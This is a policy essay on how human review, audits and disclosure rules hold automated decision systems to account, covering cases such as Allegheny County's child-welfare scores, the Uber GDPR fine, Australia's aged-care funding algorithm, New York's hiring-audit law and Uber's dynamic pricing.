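The best evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there decide whether the county should investigate reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a case in which a technical fault miscalculated some of a model's inputs, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. The tool had changed how staff made decisions, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

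For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of a county's child welfare decisions and interviewed the staff. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9% with staff deciding, but would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm's score alone. The results for accuracy were less clear, and a smaller gap does not prove that each decision was better.

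It helped that staff heard the caller's allegations, which the score did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves. They were also experienced, and the county left most decisions to them. By contrast, participants in the experiments usually had only a few facts and the advice.

Reviewers can also do harm when they overrule a score. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright studied Kentucky, where the law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges were more likely to override that default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Allegheny is therefore good evidence that review can work, but it does not show that legally required review always does.

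Green concludes from the weak evidence for review that promising human oversight makes it acceptable to use a system that is too unreliable or controversial to run alone. When the system fails, the vendor and the agency can blame the front-line official who should have caught the mistake. Green would require agencies to justify a system and show that review works before the public approves the system's use, but would not abolish review or ban algorithms.

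The Austrian case fits the point about legitimacy. The employment service won in court because advisers interviewed jobseekers and could overrule the score. That they could overrule it is little evidence of how often they would have done so, or whether they would have been right.

### What counts as a "solely" automated decision

The European Union's main rule on the subject is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a similarly significant effect.

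Operators may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an operator could try to escape it by having a clerk approve every score. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in their 2017 guidelines, which require meaningful human involvement and "not a token review". The Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance adds that reviewers need real power to overrule the system (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

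Courts have had to decide how much human involvement is enough. A group of drivers sued Uber, the ride-hailing company, for closing their accounts over alleged fraud. In 2021 a Dutch court accepted that Uber's staff had made the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in the cases of several drivers, finding that the staff's role was little more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, extended the rule to vendors in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that the score itself can be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could have denied making a decision, and the bank could not have explained the score.

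In February 2025 the same court ruled that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the secret to an authority or a court, which decides what to disclose.

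Even so, Article 22 may not cover many of the most harmful systems, because a person reviews their output. In Amsterdam's pilot, for example, an officer checked every application that Smart Check flagged. To show that such a check is only symbolic, a claimant would need records of how long reviewers took and how often they disagreed with the software. An override rate of 1% could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. An operator could find out which by secretly inserting cases with known errors, as the fault in Allegheny did by accident.

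The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules after it left the EU but later loosened them. Since 5 February 2026, it has generally permitted significant automated decisions if safeguards are in place. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automating driver suspensions (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters, August 2026). It was the second-largest penalty yet under the GDPR. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 8 October). The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

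Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers whom it suspected of fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare. The authority handling the case found that it also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the blocks counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber had also failed to tell drivers enough about how it made these decisions.

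Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company denies ever automating permanent removals and calls the fine disproportionate. Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report, gives Uber's figure of 126 drivers removed across Europe for low ratings in 2021, which excludes temporary blocks for suspected fraud. In Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber says that it ended the fraud blocks in 2021 and the ratings-based removals in 2022, and that its current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions.

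Review probably helps a driver accused of taking a detour, who can explain that the road was closed. It helps less with ratings, because a reviewer who sees only the average cannot tell whether passengers marked a driver down for his accent. Article 22 does not settle whether a company should be able to cut off someone's income because of customer ratings, even if a person reads them first.

### An Australian tool that assessors could not overrule

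Australia kept human assessors in its aged care system but removed most of their power to override it. In November 2025 the government made the Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory for deciding how much publicly funded care older people receive at home. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* describes how it works. An assessor interviews the person and records their mobility, cognition and daily life. The tool turns the answers into scores and sorts the person into one of eight funding levels, which the assessor can change only in a few predefined circumstances. A second algorithm determines the person's priority in the queue.

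Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* puts the lowest level of funding at 10,731 Australian dollars a year and the highest at 78,106. An error of one level can cost a person between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year. The government removed the override against expert advice because it wanted consistent results for thousands of people. Consistency is a respectable aim, but it is worth much less if the tool measures need badly. The tool's designers relied on experts' estimates of how much support each set of answers called for, and nobody has published evidence comparing the results with the care people turned out to need. Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate hearing revealed officials never trialled the algorithm before introducing it.

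A human still formally made each decision. According to internal notes released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), officials called assessment delegates decide the funding level but must follow the methods the rules prescribe, which for home care means using the algorithm. A law requiring only that a human make the decision would therefore have changed nothing.

Complaints soon followed. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, some people whose health had deteriorated asked for a new assessment and were assessed at a lower level. By July 2026, more than 1,000 people had asked for a review. Aged Care Guide reports that, for some of the earlier requests, reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those they ruled on. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes show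 that many decisions needed correcting, but 59% is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have a good case.

The case also illustrates Green's point about blame. *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, an openly critical article in the trade publication The Medical Republic, reports that the department holds assessors responsible when the tool produces an inappropriate result. An assessor's wrong answers can lead to a wrong funding level, but an assessor who enters everything correctly and can see that the result is wrong still cannot override it.

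Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced a bill to restore the override. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require assessment notices to explain how the tool was used and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. The Senate passed it on 2 July 2026, with only the governing Labor party opposed. Brown points out in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that Labor has enough votes in the House of Representatives to block it.

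The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, said the bill would cost 6 to 11 billion dollars and lead to waits of around five months. In *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, Egan (2026) calls these claims unsubstantiated. If much of that sum is for extra care, the government must expect assessors to raise many people's funding. That would mean either the tool underestimates need or the assessors are too generous, and only a clinical test could show which. Rae instead offered a narrower change that would let delegates refer difficult cases to the head of the department.

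On 26 October the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had run the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his finding that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components" of its own legal framework. He recommended changing the law so that assessors could override the algorithm. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* notes that he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound and that he called for an independent evaluation.

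The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). That route would help people who know they can complain and have the energy to do so, whereas an assessor with an override could correct the result before it took effect. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that a Senate committee has urged the government to change the law so that clinicians can override the algorithms.

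A 2026 government bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". iTnews reports that this covers decisions that involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objects that the minister could then automate decisions that ordinarily depend on human judgement, and that people would find it harder to have those decisions reviewed. A reviewer can check a recorded income against a payslip, but if a computer decides that a wheelchair user doesn't need a second carer, no document shows the right answer, so the reviewer would have to make the whole judgement again.

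## Do audits and disclosure rules make operators answerable?

Most human reviewers work for the operator whose software they check, but audits and disclosure rules rely on outsiders, such as regulators, researchers, journalists and affected people. Outsiders can make an operator answer for a system only if they know it exists, the operator releases the relevant facts about it, someone can interpret those facts, and someone has the power to impose a consequence.

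### Finding out that a system exists

More than 60 Australian statutes let federal agencies use computer programs to make decisions. A 2001 provision lets software make any decision that an official could make under social security law. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees freedom of information, tested whether the public could find out which agencies use these powers. Its January 2026 report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, covers 23 agencies. Staff searched each agency's website as a member of the public might and looked for outside evidence, such as news reports, but did not question the agencies.

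Four agencies disclosed that they used automated decision-making. Nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on it, although one referred to a policy that the reviewers could not find. An agency may have the power to automate decisions and not use it, so failing to mention automation does not prove that the agency is hiding it. OAIC counted only two agencies that were probably using automated decision-making without disclosing it. But if nobody outside an agency knew about a system, there would probably be no outside evidence of it.

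In its statement on artificial intelligence, one regulator said that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. The reviewers then found, in the explanatory notes to a legal instrument, that its online portal calculated fees automatically. Both statements can be true, because a fee calculator need not involve AI, but a business that read only the AI statement could easily conclude that a person had worked out its fees. A disclosure rule limited to AI would also have missed the income averaging behind Robodebt. OAIC therefore wants agencies to disclose every type of automation, from calculators to machine learning, and to list the decisions they use it for.

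Australian law already gives agencies some reason to publish their rules. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency must not disadvantage anyone by applying an unpublished rule if they could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing the rule. But a person can rely on this protection only after discovering the rule. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must also describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in significant automated decisions. Agencies have asked for restraint, and the Department of Education warned the OAIC about the administrative burden of fuller disclosure.

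New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, and says the March 2026 list was the longest so far. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, still found no complete inventory. The city relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary. It was supposed to have an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to evaluate tools and handle public complaints. By September the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing about the office's work.

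### How New York's hiring law works

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

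The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, illustrate the calculation with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The law's central measure is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

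The ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, exactly the level below which American regulators see a warning sign.

When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor must calculate the share of each group that scored above the median. The median may be far from the employer's cutoff. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median. The ratio between the two shares is 1, which suggests equality. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the women's chance of an interview is a third of the men's, while the reported ratio is still 1.

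The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies with Local Law 144 if it publishes that figure, although it may be breaking federal discrimination law. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with bad results, and that employers would choose better tools to avoid bad publicity or a lawsuit.

### Why so few audits appeared

In autumn 2023, researchers had 155 Cornell University students search online for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to half an hour on each employer. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

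The rest were not necessarily breaking the law. It applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how their recruiters treat the score. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot check that decision, so they cannot tell from a missing audit whether the employer has complied. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

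Auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. The rule can give employers with bad results a financial reason not to publish, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, whereas a published racial gap could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Selective publication would explain the difference, though the data cannot prove it.

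Later evidence suggests that employers and vendors did publish some unflattering figures. Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This percentage is not comparable with the nine out of 386 because a single audit can contain many ratios.

The law may also have deterred some use of these tools. In *Null Compliance*, one employer said it had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. But none of the reports explained its figures well enough to help applicants decide where to apply, and employers did not have to offer a human assessment unless another law required it. No law requires employers to publish how biased their human recruiters are, so an applicant who read that a tool had a ratio of 0.75 could not tell whether a recruiter would be fairer.

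### What the published figures leave out

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found that this information was missing for at least some applicants in 83% of the audits they examined. Several audits lacked it for far more people than they included in the ratios.

The effect can be large. Suppose that, besides the 100 men and 100 women in the earlier example, 20 people did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 women out of 120, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20, it selected 60 out of 120, and the ratio rises to 1. In general, if a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom the tool selected, and *x* people are missing from the data, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

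*s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*)

Gerchick and colleagues applied this reasoning to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing people belong to one group. If the missing people resembled the other applicants, the share would fall to 28%.

An audit's figures may also describe other employers' hiring. An auditor can pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can post an audit with little or none of its own data. If real records are too scarce, the auditor can use test data. Some audits used randomly generated applicant scores. Such scores do not depend on race or sex, so they cannot be used to measure how the tool treats real people.

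### What an outside auditor needs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that Local Law 144's rules do not settle how an auditor gets access to a tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Employers usually rent their tools from a vendor, so even an auditor with the employer's full cooperation may never see the training data.

The simplest tests of equal treatment, such as the impact ratio, require only each person's group and what the system decided about them. Many others, such as a comparison of false positive rates, also require a record of what actually happened. Finding the cause of a gap requires still more data, such as the inputs and the target that researchers had for the American health score. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) describe how auditors mostly get data on the operator's terms and have to work around what is missing.

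The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the model behind the childcare benefits scandal without access to the model or to individual records, using only counts of right and wrong predictions for men and women. Those counts still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. The French group La Quadrature du Net had even less data when it examined the family benefits agency's fraud model. It rebuilt the model and tested it on invented claimants, which can show what raises a score but not how many real families are affected. In the United States, reporters and researchers have used public records requests and court orders to get individual data.

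An operator can appear cooperative while giving an auditor too little data to reveal a problem. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicted reoffending among about 25,000 people on parole in Georgia. The model was seven percentage points more likely to label Black people as future offenders. When the simulated auditor received data on only 1,000 people, more than 10% of the samples showed a bias against white people instead. With 500 people, 25% did. Removing a single important input before the auditor reran the model could also produce a misleading result.

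Operators often cite privacy as a reason to withhold data, and individual records about health or crime do need protection. In their simulations, Zaccour and colleagues added random noise to the totals, which hides whether any one person is in the data. The fairness measures stayed accurate unless the sample was small or the noise extreme, which suggests that privacy is a weak reason to withhold totals. Totals would be enough to detect many disparities, though an auditor would need more information to explain them.

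### Who pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor counts as independent if it has no financial stake in the employer or in the result, but it may still want the employer to hire it again. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution that found regulated firms and outside auditors had both supplied false data. Nobody has shown that this happened in New York. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether each tool had "passed", but they found no published audit in which it had declared a failure. Clients whose tools failed may not have published the results.

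The auditing market is small, and three firms produced more than half of the reports in that collection. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) expect traditional audit firms to take much of the work created by new European and British laws on online platforms. They fear that standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines will replace researchers' more probing methods. They base this forecast on the laws and on what the firms say about themselves, not on completed audits.

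A regulator could weaken the commercial tie between auditors and operators by assigning the auditors itself and charging operators a fee. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted outside researchers get data from very large online platforms through a regulator. These researchers don't need a platform to hire them, but the arrangement does not cover welfare offices or employers' hiring software.

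### Who acts on the results

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the hiring law. This was likely to produce few cases, because an applicant who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer should have posted one. The law also gives applicants no right to sue.

The state comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's general helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

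The second comparison is especially damaging to the department because both teams had the same documents, so missing data and a vague law do not explain why one team found so much more. The department had not followed its own written procedure for these checks or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

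### Explaining a decision and explaining a system

Many disclosure rules give each affected person an explanation of their own case. In *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* (2025), Hannah Smith, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, argues that this can distract from what matters most. According to Smith, explaining why an algorithm refused someone a benefit reveals little about where the data came from, what the vendor stood to gain or what biases the design contains. Several organisations may have shaped the system, so it can be hard to find anyone to hold responsible, and companies can use trade secrecy to hide their part.

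Under the Austrian employment model, for example, an adviser could have told a jobseeker that her chance of finding work within two years was 24%, that this put her in the low group, and that her age and health had lowered the score. Even if all of this were true and clear, she would not have learned why the employment service drew the line at 25%, or why it wanted to spend most of its money on the middle group.

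Defenders of disclosure reply that people cannot challenge what they do not know about. OAIC makes this argument about individual decisions: without knowing how an agency reached a result, a person has to take it at face value. Spielkamp applies it to politics, arguing that a society can decide whether it wants a system only if the system is disclosed. Smith would keep transparency but add public monitoring and a role for citizens.

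These positions are compatible if the law requires disclosure of both the individual decision and the design of the system. The royal commission that investigated Robodebt recommended something close to this. It wanted agencies to explain in plain language how their automation works, give people a clear way to seek review, and make the underlying rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission asked the Australian government to consider new legislation. The government has accepted the recommendation and is still developing a framework.

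The hardest part is deciding how much of the design to publish. The Attorney-General's Department's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's Consultation on Part 13* (2026) warns that releasing technical details or algorithms could raise concerns about intellectual property, national security and fraud. The concern about fraud is reasonable where a claimant could use an exact rule to avoid detection. It is much weaker for the choice of target, the error rates, the vendor's contract or the reasons for a threshold, which citizens need to judge the policy. Operators also need not withhold information from everyone. The EU's Court of Justice has required companies to show claimed trade secrets to an authority or a court, and Amsterdam released the Smart Check model itself.

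Publishing a design doesn't ensure that anyone will examine it in time. The Austrian coefficients were public from 2018, but the independent test that used them didn't appear until 2025. When an American order made airline reservation systems disclose their ranking criteria in 1984, rival airlines were an obvious audience. No comparable group has the money and motive to study every disclosure on behalf of jobseekers and benefit claimants.

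### The main legal duties in late 2026

The European Union has delayed the AI Act's most demanding rules, which cover high-risk systems and include requirements for risk management, data quality and logging. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 report in the National Law Review, attributes the delay to an amendment that took effect that month. For some systems, the Act requires an outside body to check the documents showing that the system complies. Until the delayed rules apply, people in the EU who want to challenge an automated decision must rely mainly on older law, such as the GDPR.

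Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The law would have required operators to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists these among the duties the legislature dropped. Businesses had called them unworkable. The federal government had also opposed them and joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought against the state in April 2026. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May.

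Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It covers decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and essential government services. Operators must tell people when software will materially influence such a decision. If the result is unfavourable, the operator has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it. The person can then have factual errors corrected, but not predictions or scores. They can also ask for review by someone trained and able to overrule the system, but only as far as this is "commercially reasonable".

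Colorado's new AI law, which passed the state senate by 34 votes to 1 and the house by 57 to 6, keeps the explanation of individual decisions but drops the yearly assessment of the whole system. In *Clock is ticking on Colorado's new AI rules* (2026), Luitel, who builds compliance programmes, defends this compromise because it kept the rights an ordinary person can use. Those rights are valuable to someone whose file contains the wrong income, but the yearly assessment was more likely to reveal a badly chosen target or a gap between groups. Smith's objection applies more strongly to the new law than to the old one.

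Enforcement is also uncertain. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), but only the attorney general can bring a case. The state adopted its final detailed rules in November 2026, and xAI has 28 days from that adoption to ask a federal court to block the law. The attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, has proposed a statement suggesting that federal law may override even the narrower version of the law.

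According to Luitel, the court order also protects operators from later enforcement over anything they do before the 14 days end. A lender that uses software to refuse a loan on 2 January and never tells the applicant could therefore break the law without ever facing a state penalty.

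## Who profits from automated decisions, and can oversight change that?

American Airlines' competitors had the money and the motive to use the 1984 disclosure rule, and for a while the government supported them. American still kept much of the income it gained from owning SABRE, the reservation system that many travel agents depended on.

### How SABRE favoured its owner

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) recount how American Airlines and IBM began work on a flight-booking system in 1951 and launched it in 1960. It cut the time needed to book a ticket from as much as three hours to a few minutes. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States could use it to book flights on most airlines.

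American Airlines staff noticed that travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, even when another suited the customer better. They developed "screen science", choosing ranking criteria that looked neutral but favoured American's own flights, such as the airports where passengers changed planes. Later the favouritism became cruder, and the top result was often an American flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives.

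American's president, Robert Crandall, defended this advantage to Congress as the reason for building SABRE. His argument had some merit, since American had paid for the system and a supermarket may likewise put its own brand at eye level. According to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, American and United, which owned the second large system, saw their profits as a justifiable return on innovation and enterprise.

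The supermarket comparison fails because other airlines could not take their business elsewhere. Rezendes (1988), in *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry*, testimony by a GAO official, reports that Continental Airlines refused to pay booking fees to one of the smaller systems in 1984 but gave in after six weeks because it believed it was losing too much revenue. Rezendes also rejects the argument about risk. In the mid-1970s only American and United had networks large enough to make such a system worth building, and a federal regulator had awarded them those routes. Part of the reward attributed to their enterprise therefore came from an earlier government decision.

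### What the 1984 rule changed

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airlines, issued rules that took effect in November 1984. System owners had to disclose their ranking criteria and the weight of each, remove bias from their displays, sell the data their systems generated at a reasonable price, and set booking fees without discriminating between airlines.

A notice in the Federal Register (1997) explains that the ban on bias did not prohibit every unfair display. Owners could not rank flights by the identity of the airline, but a system could still, for example, prefer connections on a single airline to connections between two airlines. By 1997 the Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the board, thought stricter rules were necessary.

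The owners' extra ticket sales fell only modestly. The owners estimated that having a system raised an airline's revenue by 9 to 24% before the rules and by 9 to 15% afterwards. The department's estimate for the later period was higher, at 12 to 40%. It attributed the persistent gain to a "halo effect", in which agents favoured the airline that supplied their system because they had a continuing business relationship with it. A later GAO report also noted that a system shared hardware and software with its owner's internal reservations, which could make the owner's flights easier and more reliable to book.

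Travel agents could not easily leave, either. American's contracts typically ran for five years, required a minimum level of use and imposed heavy damages on anyone who left early. In 1986 only 1,107 of the country's 24,693 subscribing agents switched systems.

American complied with the rule on fees by charging every airline the same amount, which lowered the fee for some airlines and raised it by as much as 600% for others. By 1986 the usual fee was $1.85 for each leg of a journey, about double what a booking cost the large systems to provide. Because the rule required only equal treatment, American could comply while overcharging all its competitors.

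The airlines eventually sold their reservation systems. By the time the Department of Transportation issued *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), no US airline owned or controlled one, and airlines were selling more and more tickets on their own websites. The department let the last rules against biased displays expire on 31 July 2004, because airline ownership had been the main reason for them. It acknowledged that an independent system might still sell a better position on the screen.

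### Why maximising profit can count as fair

Airlines that SABRE pushed down the list could complain of bias. Objecting is harder when an operator applies one standard to everybody and that standard is its own profit. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that most common measures of fairness cannot detect a problem here. Under these measures, a system is fair if it treats people of equal merit equally, where "merit" means whatever the operator wants to maximise.

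Suppose a warehouse pays £144 a day and hires anyone whose work brings in more than that. Anna would bring in £160. Beatriz would bring in £140, because she has to leave early to look after her father. The warehouse's hiring software predicts both figures perfectly, so the warehouse hires only Anna.

The company has made no mistake by its own standard. If it treats all applicants this way, everyone it hires is profitable and everyone it rejects is not. Its error rates are zero in every group, and its positive predictions are always right. With perfect prediction, the conflict between fairness measures disappears. The company might still hire 80% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. New York's impact ratio, which compares selection rates without accounting for merit, would show that gap but not the difference between Anna and Beatriz, who are both women.

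Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, proves a more general version for yes-or-no outcomes. The closer an operator comes to maximum profit, the smaller the gaps in the usual error rates must be.

Kasy and Abebe propose two other ways to judge a system. One is to estimate its effect on people's welfare. Suppose Anna has another £81 a day from elsewhere and Beatriz has no other income. A simple measure of welfare adds up the square roots of people's incomes, so that an extra pound counts more when it goes to someone poorer. If the company hires only Anna, she has £225 and Beatriz has nothing, so the total is 15 + 0 = 15. If it hires both, the total is 15 + 12 = 27, and the company earns £4 a day less.

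The other way is to look at power, by working backwards from a decision to the value it places on each person. If hiring someone costs the operator *c* and raises that person's income by *g*, a refusal makes sense only if the operator gives her gain a weight *ω* such that

*ω* < *c*/*g*

For Beatriz, *c* is £4 and *g* is £144, so a pound for her must count for less than 3p of the company's profit. Kasy and Abebe treat such weights as one measure of people's social power. They would also ask who owns the data and who chooses the goal.

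They tested their approach on COMPAS records from Florida. In a simulation with perfect prediction, a flag was equally reliable for Black and white defendants, since everyone flagged reoffended. Black defendants still spent an average of 23 days longer in jail than white defendants, about the same gap as with the real scores. Jail terms also became more unequal overall, with the range covering the middle half of defendants growing from 25 to 60 days. Lowering every Black defendant's score by one point and raising every white defendant's by one cut the racial gap to 12 days but made flags less equally reliable. These figures depend on the strong assumption that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, scores were assigned as if at random.

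Kasy points out that a welfare measure requires someone to decide whose welfare counts, how to measure it and how to weigh one person's gain against another's. The square root above is one choice among many, and it leaves out the company's owners, who may be pensioners with small savings. An auditor who replaces a fairness measure with a welfare measure still needs somebody to make these political choices.

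One can also sympathise with Beatriz and deny that her employer owes her a job. The state could pay for her father's care and leave the company to hire as it likes. This argument is reasonable for a warehouse but much weaker for a welfare office, which exists to improve people's lives and cannot pass that task to someone else.

The usual measures still have some value despite the argument about perfect prediction, because no real system predicts perfectly. Kasy grants that bias is worth studying as one cause of inequality, and cites an American health score that harmed Black patients because it used a poor proxy. But if the injustice lies in a system's goal, better prediction cannot remove it.

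### What happened to Uber drivers' pay

Software that sets pay can move money away from a whole workforce without treating any group of workers worse than another, so a bias audit might find nothing wrong.

Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare in the UK, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing "dynamic pricing" in London. Under this system, software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers cannot see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

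Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) got the figures in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* by using data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, and 258 drivers volunteered records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Drivers also helped choose what to measure.

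| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per hour of driving passengers | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before the change with the year after it. Drivers still have to cover fuel, insurance and maintenance from this pay. The surplus is what Uber has left from fares after paying drivers, before its other costs. It was 38% higher from March 2023 to October 2024 than from January 2020 to February 2022. Binns and colleagues do not say that they adjusted the surplus for inflation, so rising prices may explain part of the increase.

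Uber has said that its share remained stable, and its average share per trip did stay at 25%. Its surplus could still grow because it took a larger percentage of expensive fares. Suppose Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The percentages average 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, compared with £12.50 under a fixed 25% share. On some real trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

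Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Pay also became harder to predict. A model trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well, but one trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far less accurately than guessing the average. A model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may be able to relearn which trips are worth taking.

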